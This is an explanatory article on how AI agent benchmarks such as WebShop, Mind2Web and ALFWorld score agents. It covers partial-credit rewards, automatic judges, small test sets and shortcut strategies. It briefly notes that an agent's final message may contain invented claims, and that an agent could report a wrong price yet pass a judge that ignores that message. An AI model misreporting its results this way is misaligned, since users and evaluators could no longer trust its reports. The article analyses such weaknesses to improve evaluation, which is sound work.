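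| Sneakers that meet every requirement | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Sneakers in the wrong colour | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Sneakers in the wrong colour that cost $100 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A clearly different product that meets every requirement | 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 0.1 |

Researchers report a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the share of episodes with a reward of 1. An agent that buys the sneakers in the wrong colour gets a reward of 0.75, but the episode does not count as a success. An agent that made this mistake every time would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero.

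The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues trained an agent on human demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on the reward. Its task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent had learned to look at fewer products and buy sooner. It did better on attributes, type and price, but worse on options.

### Where the scoring goes wrong

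The agent can earn the full reward without buying the target product. If the instruction asks only for a red shirt, any red shirt within the price limit can earn it, even if the crowd worker was looking at a different one.

Products other than the target probably often earn the full reward. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden attributes and tried every product and every combination of options in the results of a single search. With the instruction itself as the query, it earned the full reward on 85.4% of the 500 test instructions. Such a search misses the target more than half of the time, so the program must have succeeded with another product on roughly a third of the instructions or more.

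Accepting substitutes makes the test fairer, but whether a substitute counts depends on text matching. According to *ShopSimulator* (2026), a later shopping benchmark that reuses WebShop's reward, the code compares phrases by fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. If an attribute is missing from the product's list, the code searches for it in the title and description.

This kind of matching can be too strict. A bag that the seller calls "easy carry" gets no credit for being "lightweight". Yao and colleagues rescored 200 human purchases by hand, giving credit for synonyms, and average workers' task score rose from 74.9 to 76.3. The score of the best workers, whom they called experts, rose from 81.5 to 89.9, so strict matching accounted for nearly half of the points the experts had seemed to miss.

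The scoring program can also be too lenient. If a matching phrase anywhere in the description earns credit, a shoe described as "not waterproof" could pass as waterproof. The manual rescoring was unlikely to reveal such cases because its rules differed from the program's mainly in giving extra credit.

The program also ignores pictures. The guidelines told participants, for example, not to treat socks as a match if they look blue in the photo but the text never mentions the colour, even though a real customer would accept them.

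An agent can also earn substantial partial credit for a poor match. In an episode from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the instruction specified purple and extra small, but the agent bought from a listing that displayed neither option and still earned a substantial part of the reward. Success rates are a better guide than task scores to whether a buyer would keep the product.

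### Results in 2022

Yao and colleagues compared their trained agents with people and with a simple rule-based agent that searches for the exact text of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. Later the same year, ReAct prompted PaLM-540B with one example purchase.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Agent trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
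| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| PaLM-540B, actions only | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| PaLM-540B with ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Average crowd workers | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Expert crowd workers | 82.1 | 59.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory. Models can't answer from memory in WebShop, since they can't recall which product a crowd worker was looking at. PaLM's success rate there was ten points higher when it wrote out thoughts than when it only took actions. The thoughts helped the model connect an instruction with a listing, for example by noting that a bench measuring 39 by 18 by 18 inches would do as a "space-saving" one.

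People scored lower than one might expect on an ordinary errand. Yao and colleagues warn that the task takes patience and consistency, which some of the crowd workers lacked. Many failed because they searched once and bought the first plausible item without checking its options. The "experts" were just the seven best performers among 13 recruits, and even within this group success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Strict text matching lowered their scores further. An agent that succeeds more than 59.6% of the time has satisfied the scoring program more often than a small group of paid participants, which is a weaker achievement than shopping better than a careful customer.

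Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 of the test instructions and no further training. Scripts converted each live page into WebShop's simplified text and stopped short of the final purchase. The agent trained on demonstrations succeeded on 27% of the instructions on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its 29% in the simulation. People succeeded on 65% on Amazon and 40% on eBay.

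These results are good evidence that the agent learned something about shopping in general as well as the quirks of one search engine. They are weaker evidence that it could use real websites, because the scripts handled the page layout and the agent never went through a checkout.

### Have agents passed the human figure?

By 2024 agents had caught up with the average crowd worker. In *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024), an agent that learned from its own attempts matched average human performance on the first try and closed the gap with experts when it could try repeatedly. The agent in *Agent Q* (2024) reached 50.5% using tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing one.

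Scores from 2026 are well above 59.6%, although they were measured under different conditions from the human score. For *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team used one AI system to improve the prompts, tools and control rules around another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 60% to 76%, and GPT-5.4's from 55% to 73%. But the team used only 100 tasks, counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and measured the improvement on the same tasks it had used for tuning.

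The highest scores come from small models with special training. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 7.8% to 82.6%. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2% with a different training method.

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses only 1,000 products instead of the full catalogue, so there are far fewer wrong products for a vague query to return.

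*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses a version closer to the original, with 100,000 products and human-written instructions. A 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 28 of 100 tasks. These studies differ in more than catalogue size, so comparing their scores does not show how much catalogue size matters.

The step limit also affects scores. In a trial run for *Repairs for Whom?*, a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of episodes when the limit was 15, and the researchers raised it to 25. A tight limit may partly explain some strangely low figures in the two reinforcement-learning papers, which both list GPT-4o at 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35.9%. Gemini's task score of 42.5 is below the 45.6 of the 2022 rule that buys the first result. Gemini 2.5 Pro can surely shop better than that, but an agent that never buys anything scores zero, while the rule always buys something. Both papers took these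 figures from earlier work, and the test conditions probably influenced them more than the models' abilities did.

Agents' reported scores have therefore passed the human figure, but the test conditions vary too much for a like-for-like comparison. All the general-purpose models named here are well behind the leading models of late 2026. One of those leading models would very probably beat 59.6% on the original test, but a conclusive result would require the full catalogue, human-written instructions and a single attempt.

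### The remaining failures

Choosing product options was the agents' biggest weakness in 2022, when experts outscored the agent trained on demonstrations by 28 points on it, and it is still a common cause of failure. In half of the 62 failed episodes classified in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent had found broadly the right product but chosen the wrong size, colour or quantity. *SkillPyramid* (2026) reports the same mistake. It also reports searches that left out a rare but essential word from the instruction and so returned similar products that did not fit.

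In another 27% of the 62 episodes, the agent ran out of steps, typically after going back and forth between searches and products. In one case it tried to buy from a page where the purchase button did not work. The shop returned "Invalid action!", and the agent repeated the command until it had used all 15 steps. Going back one page would have solved the problem, as it did for another agent in the same situation.

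Some failures may be beyond any agent's control. The exhaustive program, which had access to all the hidden attributes, still failed on 14.6% of instructions when it searched for the instruction text, and on 12.2% when it used a human expert's last query. Better queries might have prevented some of these failures, so the figures do not set a firm upper limit on an agent's success rate. The price limits add a little noise because the original code draws them at random each time it starts. *Repairs for Whom?* had to fix the random seed to keep them constant.

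### A request with no correct purchase

A WebShop score measures how well an agent can search a catalogue and match products to a stated specification. This takes some interpretation, such as recognising that a shoe for rainy weather should be waterproof. But the person who wrote the instruction had already decided what to buy. As *ChatShop* (2024) points out, the instruction is the only specification of the task, so it is meant to contain enough information to identify the right product.

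Many real requests are less complete than those in WebShop. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares ways of connecting agents to online shops, found higher error rates when the product description was vague. Agents also tended to accept products that met all but one requirement. These vague searches still had reference answers, so an evaluator could tell which products were wrong.

Suppose someone asks for "a good gift for my father". The request includes no attributes, options or price, so there is nothing to count in the fraction. The reward then depends almost entirely on r_type, which compares the purchase with a target product. Because this request has no target product, the formula has no correct value for it.

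WebShop's designers could choose a target product for the father's gift, but the score would then measure how well the agent had guessed what was on the crowd worker's screen. If the worker had been looking at a leather wallet, an agent that bought a similar wallet might earn the full reward, and one that bought a gardening book would earn little or nothing, even if the father already owned three wallets and spent every weekend in the garden.

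A more detailed request, such as "A gardening book for a beginner, in large print, under 30 dollars", would be easier to score. It gives attributes, an option and a price limit, so WebShop could handle it well. But someone would already have done the hard part of working out what the father would like. A human shop assistant would probably start by asking about him, and a WebShop agent has no action for asking questions.

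## Web navigation in Mind2Web

Mind2Web tests whether an agent can navigate real websites, which differ far more in layout than the four types of page in WebShop's single shop. The average page in Mind2Web contains 1,135 elements, such as links, text fields and menus. Each of the 2,350 tasks, on 137 websites, gives the agent a goal but not the steps. For example, an instruction might be to find tomorrow's weather in New York, with no mention of the location field or the search button.

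### How people proposed and recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues chose sites popular in the United States from five domains: travel, shopping, entertainment, information and services. Crowd workers picked a site, looked at ten sample tasks written by ChatGPT and proposed up to five of their own. The researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to the samples.

The workers then demonstrated their tasks in a browser. They first practised, closed any pop-up windows and cleared any CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors), so that the recording would contain only the steps the task required. At each step they chose an element on the page and then whether to click it, type text into it or select an option from it. If a click would have had real consequences, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, the software recorded it without carrying it out.

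The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings, discarded 61 and reworded 390 of the remaining descriptions to match the recorded actions. For example, if a worker had set a particular filter, the description had to mention it. Mind2Web instructions are therefore meant to be as complete as WebShop's, so an agent should not need to ask what the person wants. The tasks take 7.3 steps on average.

Deng and colleagues set aside 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three test sets:

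- **New task:** 252 tasks on 69 websites that a trained model has probably seen before.
- **New website:** 177 tasks on unfamiliar websites in familiar domains.
- **New domain:** 912 tasks on 73 websites in information and services, two domains that the training set leaves out.

### A single step and its scores

The model gets the goal, a saved page and the correct earlier actions. It has to pick an element on the page and an operation, and supply the text or option if the operation needs one.

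Even after some cleaning, the pages had an average of 580 elements, too many for the large language models of 2023 to process cheaply, if at all. Deng and colleagues therefore used a small language model to rank the elements and keep the best 50. A larger model chose from these in groups of five, each with a "none of these" option, and its choices went into new groups until one element was left. The small model kept the right element 85% to 89% of the time. When it didn't, the larger model could not get the step right.

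The benchmark reports four scores:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps in which the model picks an acceptable element.
- **Operation F1** measures the word overlap between the predicted operation and the recorded one, including any text to type or option to select.
- **Step success rate** is the share of steps in which both the element and the operation are correct.
- **Task success rate** is the share of tasks in which every step is correct.

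Suppose the worker typed "New York" into a destination field, and the model picks the right field but predicts "New York City". If the word "type" counts as part of the operation, the model's four words include all three of the worker's, so operation F1 is 0.86. The step and the task still fail, even if the real website would have accepted either name.

In 2023 Deng and colleagues trained versions of Flan-T5, a Google language model, on the 1,009 training tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 saw only three examples. Each cell gives the step success rate, then the task success rate:

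| Model | New task | New website | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, large | 50.3% / 7.1% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 37.3% / 2.7% |
| Flan-T5, extra large | 52.0% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 5.1% | 39.6% / 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% / 0.8% | 16.2% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 36.2% / 2.0% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 26.4% / 2.0% |

The task success rates are based on very few completed tasks. The extra-large Flan-T5 completed 13 of the 252 tasks in the new-task set. GPT-4 attempted only 50 tasks in each set, because of the cost, and completed one in each. GPT-3.5 did badly partly because it kept choosing "none of these", explaining that the task could not be finished on the current page. This was usually true, since most tasks span several pages, but the model only had to choose the next step.

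### From half the steps to a twentieth of the tasks

If errors were independent, a model that got 52% of steps right would complete 0.52^7.3 ≈ 0.8% of tasks. The extra-large Flan-T5 completed 5.2%, about six times as many.

Some of the difference comes from the mix of short and long tasks. If half the tasks took four steps and the other half took ten or eleven, a model whose errors were independent would complete about 3.7% of tasks, nearly all of them short. Errors probably also cluster by task, so a model gets almost every step right on some tasks and fails repeatedly on others. The averages alone are not enough to determine how much each effect contributes.

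A later model had almost the same step score but completed no tasks, because it got at least one step wrong in each. *SCRIBEAGENT* (Shen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on recordings of people using workplace and other websites, and the larger model got 51.2% of steps right on the new-task set. One reason for its failures was that it had learned from the recordings to click on a text field before typing in it, whereas the correct step in Mind2Web is to type immediately. The extra click would be harmless on most real websites, but in Mind2Web it could make the model fail any task that involved typing.

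### Correct actions that count as errors

Shen and colleagues found that their models also lost points for choosing an element that did the same thing as the recorded one. For example, a person can see the next page of results by clicking either "next" or the page number. If the worker clicked "next", an agent that picks the number fails the step.

They also complain that the test rejects elements nested inside the correct one, such as the text inside a button. This conflicts with the original paper, where Deng and colleagues describe a rule for accepting the visible parts of a clickable element. Neither paper claims that the official scoring recognises equivalent elements elsewhere on the page.

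When Shen and colleagues relaxed the scoring, the version of their larger model that chose directly from the full page completed between 5.7% and 11.8% of tasks, depending on the test set, up from none. Its element accuracy on new websites rose from 34.1% to 67.3%. These gains combine the effect of accepting duplicate elements with that of another change, in which the researchers converted the model's clicks on text fields into typing. The relaxed rule may also be too generous. It accepts any element with the same type and text as the recorded one, but a page of flights may have ten identical "Select" buttons, each for a different flight.

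The order of steps causes a similar problem. Someone booking a flight can enter the destination or the date first. If the worker began with the date and the agent begins with the destination, the agent fails that step. At the next step, the history shows that the date has already been entered, so the agent enters the destination and gets the step right. It still fails the whole task because of that one step, although its plan was good.

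In other respects the test is easier than using a real website. It supplies the correct history, so an agent never has to notice or undo its own mistakes, and the saved pages omit the pop-ups that the workers closed in advance. A Mind2Web score can therefore be too low because the test rejects valid alternatives, or too high because it doesn't test recovery from mistakes. Only a trial on the real website can show which error is larger.

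### From saved pages to live websites

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) compared offline and live tests of SeeAct, an agent that looks at webpages through GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The results differed considerably, largely because there was often more than one way to complete a task. On live websites, SeeAct completed 50% of tasks with help from an "oracle" that always found the element it meant. The oracle and the images account for some of the difference between this result and the 2% of tasks that GPT-4 completed offline.

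Saved pages also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were no longer possible or had a recording that no longer matched the site. They built a live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites: 167 of the original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from an earlier live version and 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots, and promised to replace tasks that stop working.

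A task is easy if a person needs up to five steps to complete it, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need more. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* gives an example of a hard task, in which the agent must find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa.

Xue and colleagues were partly responding to success rates of about 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark with 15 websites. They suspected its tasks were too easy, so they wrote a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

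They then ran six agents on all 300 tasks, telling them to start on the given website and not to use Google. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. An automatic judge, WebJudge, assessed the same attempts using OpenAI's o4-mini model:

| Agent | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, WebJudge | Attempts on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |
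| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |

The live test revealed behaviour that saved pages cannot show. Operator often rechecked the requirements and corrected filters it had missed. Agents usually took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into pop-ups. For Operator and two other agents, failed attempts were nearly twice as long as successful ones.

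### How reliable are automatic judges?

A live website has no fixed answer key, and human judges are slow and expensive. WebJudge replaces them with a language model, which works in three steps:

1. It lists the key requirements in the task description, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot from the attempt, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
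3. It reads the task, the requirements, the agent's actions and the selected screenshots, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

The selection matters because some of Operator's attempts produced more than 100 screenshots. One earlier judge used only the last screenshot, so it missed the steps before it. Another used all of them, which was more than the model could handle. With o4-mini, both matched human judgments about 79% of the time, compared with 85.7% for WebJudge.

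WebJudge's success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, partly because its mistakes cancel out. For Operator, the two rates differ by 3 points, or 9 of 300 tasks, but WebJudge and the human judges disagreed on about 49 tasks. WebJudge must have rejected about 29 attempts that people accepted and accepted about 20 that they rejected. It is more reliable for comparing agents' overall scores than for deciding whether a particular attempt succeeded. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* puts WebJudge's error in overall scores at 6 to 10%, though Careerflow sells human evaluation and has an interest in the comparison.

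WebJudge also does not evaluate the agent's final message to the user. The leaderboard rules of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, forbid including this message in the judge's input because it may contain invented claims that could mislead the judge. But an agent asked for a hotel's price could then open the right page, report the wrong price and still pass.

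*AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compares automatic judges on recorded attempts from five web benchmarks, found that fixed rules tend to undercount successes. Xue and colleagues checked WebJudge on a sample of attempts from one such benchmark, WebArena, which has working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. People accepted 55.1% of the sampled attempts by a Claude 3.7 agent, whereas WebArena's rules accepted 30.8%.

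Human judgments are not fully reliable either. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8. In one of these, the agent was supposed to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. An automatic judge that caught such mistakes would lose points for disagreeing with the annotators.

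### Live scores by 2026

Agents improved quickly on Online-Mind2Web. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested SeeAct and Browser Use with 12 language models, and the best combination, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored 42.3%. By August 2026, the highest score under human evaluation was 97.7%, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. The top-scoring agent, from the company Hark, completed every easy and hard task and failed about seven medium ones.

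Yutori's competing agent scored 97.3% under the same kind of evaluation, up from 78.7% for a preview version from November 2025. The two leaders differ by one task. The makers of another agent, Blink, report a perfect score, and Müller reports 97% for Browser Use, which scored 30% in the tests by Xue and colleagues. The benchmark can no longer separate the best agents. Its 300 tasks are also public, so developers can tune their agents to them, and the same agents may do less well on other sites.

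Scores on the original test have stayed much lower. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 18.9% as the best task success rate for December 2025, from a system based on DeepSeek-V3. The strict scoring probably explains much of the gap, though DeepSeek-V3 is also weaker than the models behind the leading live agents.

Some newer agents don't fit Mind2Web's original format. Microsoft describes one that controls the browser by writing short programs, each of which can carry out many clicks and text entries. Mind2Web scores one element and one operation at a time, so it could not grade such an agent without changes.

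### Mind2Web 2 and long searches

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks that require an agent to gather information from many pages and write an answer with sources. People who tried 30 of them averaged 110 pages, 8 websites and 18 minutes per task. Many answers, such as prices and hotel availability, change over time, so a fixed answer key would go out of date.

Instead, they wrote a tree of criteria for each task, with an average of 50 nodes. Each criterion at the end of a branch gets 0 or 1, and the program combines these scores upwards. Some criteria are critical, and the score *s* of a node depends on the criteria directly below it:

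- If any critical criterion scores less than 1, *s* = 0.
- If all the critical criteria score 1, *s* is the average of the non-critical ones.
- If there are only critical criteria and all score 1, *s* = 1.

In one task, an agent has to choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The budget is a critical requirement, so an answer that exceeds it scores 0. The individual pieces are non-critical, so an answer within the budget that has four suitable pieces scores 4/5 = 0.8. Every requirement for the wardrobe is critical, so a wardrobe that misses one adds nothing to the score. The task counts as a success only if the final score is 1.

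Each task has its own judging program, which uses o4-mini to extract claims from the answer and check them against the cited pages. The designers compared the programs' decisions with a person's on 720 checks, covering 30 answers. The programs and the person disagreed on 35 checks, but a review found that the person had been wrong on 27 of them. The designers attributed 7 of the other disagreements to program errors and the last to conflicting sources, which gives the programs an accuracy of 99%.

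The paper contrasts this with the figures below 90% for judges of simpler web tasks, but those figures are for whole attempts, while the 99% is for individual checks. If each of the seven errors affected a different answer, only 23 of the 30 answers (77%) were judged without error. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the second look covered only disagreements and would have missed any check that the person and the program both got wrong.

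OpenAI Deep Research, the best of ten systems in 2025, succeeded on 28% of the tasks, while people succeeded on 54% of the 30 tasks they attempted. Operator succeeded on 10%, although it had completed 61% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. It scored lower partly because the tasks were longer. It also often opened the right page but gave the wrong address for it in its answer, a mistake that is not counted in Online-Mind2Web.

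Published results have improved more slowly on Mind2Web 2 than on Online-Mind2Web. In May 2026, the top entry in Wizwand's *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2* was Quest-35B, which scored 30.7, compared with 28 for the 2025 OpenAI system. These entries predate the leading models of late 2026, so they do not show how close current agents are to the human score.

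## Household and laboratory tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, unlike in Mind2Web, an agent's earlier actions change the situation it faces later. An agent that throws away an egg before heating it has to get it out of the bin, and one that forgets to water a plant will find it dead. Researchers therefore often use the two benchmarks to test planning, the ability to choose a sequence of actions towards a goal and revise it when something unexpected happens.

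Searching and following a script can both look like planning. An agent that looks for an egg in the fridge, then on the countertop and then in the cabinets may only be trying likely places. It may also be following a script if the same steps (find, take, heat, put) work for every task of that kind. The agent has to plan in the full sense when no script fits, for example when the stove is broken and it has to find another way to boil water.

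*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between epistemic actions, which gather information, and pragmatic actions, which bring the goal closer. Opening a drawer to see what is inside is epistemic, and putting the egg in the microwave is pragmatic. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) requires a model to declare before each ALFWorld task whether a predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search-based plan suits it best. A success rate does not separate these types of action and plan, so readers have to look at what the tasks require.

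### Six kinds of chore

Shridhar and colleagues made ALFWorld by turning scenes from ALFRED, a benchmark set in a simulated 3D house, into text games. Each game takes place in one room, a smaller space than the whole apartments of a similar simulator called VirtualHome, as *TESS* (2026) points out. There are 120 rooms in all: 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The chores come in six types:

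| Task type | Example | Test games in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 23 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 17 |

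These add up to the 134 games on which most papers report results. Another 140 test games take place in rooms from the training set, with the objects rearranged.

Suppose the instruction is "heat some egg and put it in garbagecan". The opening text lists everything in the kitchen that can hold an object, but not what each one contains. A typical game might then go as follows:

1. `go to fridge 1`. The game replies that the fridge is closed.
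2. `open fridge 1`. The game lists the contents, which include an egg.
3. `take egg 1 from fridge 1`
4. `go to microwave 1`
5. `heat egg 1 with microwave 1`
6. `go to garbagecan 1`
7. `put egg 1 in/on garbagecan 1`. The game replies "You won!"

The agent searches for the egg in the first two steps, then follows a fixed script for the other five. If the egg weren't in the fridge, the agent would try the countertop next, and the script would stay the same. The commands also simplify the task, since `heat` covers everything involved in using a microwave and `go to` includes finding a route across the room.

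*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the environment replies "Nothing happens" whichever precondition is missing. The agent has to work out whether it got the name wrong, stood in the wrong place or forgot to pick something up.

### From text to a simulated house

Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, in text and then tested it in the 3D house. It has three parts: a text agent that chooses commands, an image recogniser that turns each view into a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1", and a controller that translates the commands into small movements.

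The best version trained on all six task types won 35% of the unfamiliar games in text, but completed 10% of the corresponding tasks in the 3D house. With perfect object recognition and navigation, it reached 26%. Part of the remaining gap comes from physics that the text games leave out, such as whether a large pot fits in a particular microwave. ALFWorld builds its instructions from a few fixed templates. When people wrote the instructions in their own words, using verbs such as "chill" and "rinse", success in the 3D house fell from 10% to 3%.

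Training in text still helped. When Shridhar and colleagues gave agents perfect vision in the 3D house, one trained only in text peaked at 34% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 23% for one trained in 3D. Text training was also about seven times faster. The agent trained in 3D did better in rooms it already knew, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. Language-model agents usually play only the text version, and BUTLER's results give reason to doubt that their scores predict what a household robot could do.

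### What written reasoning added

For ReAct, Yao and colleagues wrote three example games for each task type and made six prompts from pairs of them. PaLM-540B won 71% of the 134 games with the best set of prompts, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. Without written thoughts, it won 45% at best. BUTLER's best result had been 37%, after training on 100,000 expert games per task type.

Yao and colleagues read the games and found that the model without thoughts often failed to split a goal into subgoals, or lost track of what it had already done. They also tested a version whose thoughts were limited to the state of the room and what remained to be done. This version reached 53% at best. It often misjudged whether a subgoal was complete, and it had trouble guessing where an object was.

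Written reasoning therefore helped models both search and follow a set sequence of steps. The results are weaker evidence of planning, because each prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of chore, so a model asked to heat an egg had just read how to heat something else.

### How precise is a score from 134 games?

A set of 134 games is small enough for luck to matter. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and it plays *n* games, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an agent that wins 90% of 134 games:

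√(0.9 × 0.1 / 134) ≈ 0.026

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 5 points here. The agent's true rate could plausibly be from 85% to 95%.

Comparing two agents adds a second source of error. If both score around 90% and their scores vary independently, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. But both agents play the same games, so if they tend to fail the same ones, some of the random variation cancels out and a game-by-game comparison can detect a smaller difference. However, there are more test games than rooms in the whole simulator, so some games share a room, and an agent that does badly in one room may lose several games at once.

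ReAct's 26-point lead over the version without thoughts is far too large to be luck, although reporting the best of six trials inflates both scores. The three-point gap between ReAct's worst trial and the other version's best is a difference of four games, which would be weak evidence on its own.

The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it gives an error of almost zero. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would still have about a 7% chance of winning all 134 games. Scores for single task types are much less precise than the total. In the pick-two category, for example, one game is worth 6 percentage points.

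### ALFWorld scores in 2026

Several systems now score close to 100%. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7%, and 98.3% for an earlier system, WALL-E 2.0, a difference of about half a game. The paper describes this as a "saturated regime". Small models can also score above 90% with training. *Depth Before Breadth* reports 90.1% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 96.1% for one with 7 billion. At the larger size, its method scores 5.3 points higher than GiGPO, a competing reinforcement-learning method. A gap of that size could be luck when each agent plays the 134 games only once.

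*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* is more informative because it also reports how the score improved. The paper's own agent succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a GiGPO agent. It revisited places much less often (18.9% of the time, compared with 31.5%), but the share of its actions that were possible in the current situation was no higher. It seems to search better without knowing more about what each action requires.

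Other recent scores are far lower. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna won around 70% of the games when it had no memory of earlier games. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tests how well models choose an agent's actions, and GPT Luna won 55% of the games there. The percentages for each task type imply that it won 51 of the 59 games that involve only finding, moving or examining things, but just 23 of the 75 that also require cleaning, heating or cooling something. PaLM-540B reached 96% on heating tasks in its best trial in 2022, so the recent model's trouble probably comes from the set-up rather than from not knowing how to heat things.

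The rules vary from paper to paper too. BUTLER had 50 steps per game during training, Kumar and colleagues allow 30, and *LifeMem* (2026) allows 20. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides ALFWorld into separate domains instead of using the standard split. Three of its comparison methods scored between 2% and 52%, even in domains that counted as familiar. Scores on the standard text games no longer separate the best systems, but a model that does well on the games in one format may do badly in another.

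### A fixed script that wins every game

Yao and colleagues described ALFWorld as a challenge in planning, keeping track of subgoals and exploring systematically, with some tasks taking an expert more than 50 steps. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested how much of this it really requires. They wrote a simple program called Patrol, which contains no language model:

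1. It counts how often each type of object was in each type of place in the training games, and searches the places in that order.
2. At each stop it opens whatever is closed and checks one fact, whether the object is there.
3. Once it has the object, it runs a fixed script for the task type.

For example, when the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol looks in cabinets 6 and 5, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, then takes it, cleans it and puts it away. The game takes ten steps. Patrol won all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 in familiar rooms. The rule-based expert that comes with ALFWorld, which can read the hidden state of the game, won 90.3% of the games in unfamiliar rooms.

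An agent can therefore get a perfect score with search and six scripts, though other agents may succeed differently. Patrol's programmers knew the six task types in advance and took the search order from the training games. A general-purpose model without such training has to work out the steps and the search order itself, so its score reflects knowledge of where people keep things and how to break a chore into steps. Search and scripts are a more likely explanation for the scores of agents trained on ALFWorld, which have practised the same six chores in thousands of games and could have learned much the same routine.

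Many of these agents also get more help than the original design allowed. The prompt in *AdaStep* (2026), for instance, lists every action possible at the current step. This list reveals where the object is, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only if the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that read the list and ignored the description of the room also won all 134 games. When Chen and Chen added fake "take" actions to the list at every stop, that version's success rate fell to 18.7%.

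Shridhar and colleagues tried such lists in 2020 but abandoned them. Their agents learned to rely on the lists without learning what each action requires, and then completed no tasks in the 3D house.

Chen and Chen ran similar tests on agents trained by reinforcement learning. These are the results for the strongest, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GiGPO:

| Condition | Success rate |
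|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% |
| No descriptions, correct list of actions | 74.6% |
| Descriptions, but fake "take" actions in the list | 83.6% |
| No descriptions and fake actions | 23.9% |
| 30% of actions on objects fail without notice | 87.3% |
| Correct hint about where the object is | 99.3% |
| False hint about where the object is | 64.9% |

The agent could win three quarters of the games when it saw only the list of its possible actions. It also used the descriptions, since it did nearly as well as usual when the list was misleading. A false hint hurt performance more than either fake actions or silent failures, because the agent always went first to the place named in the hint and often didn't recover.

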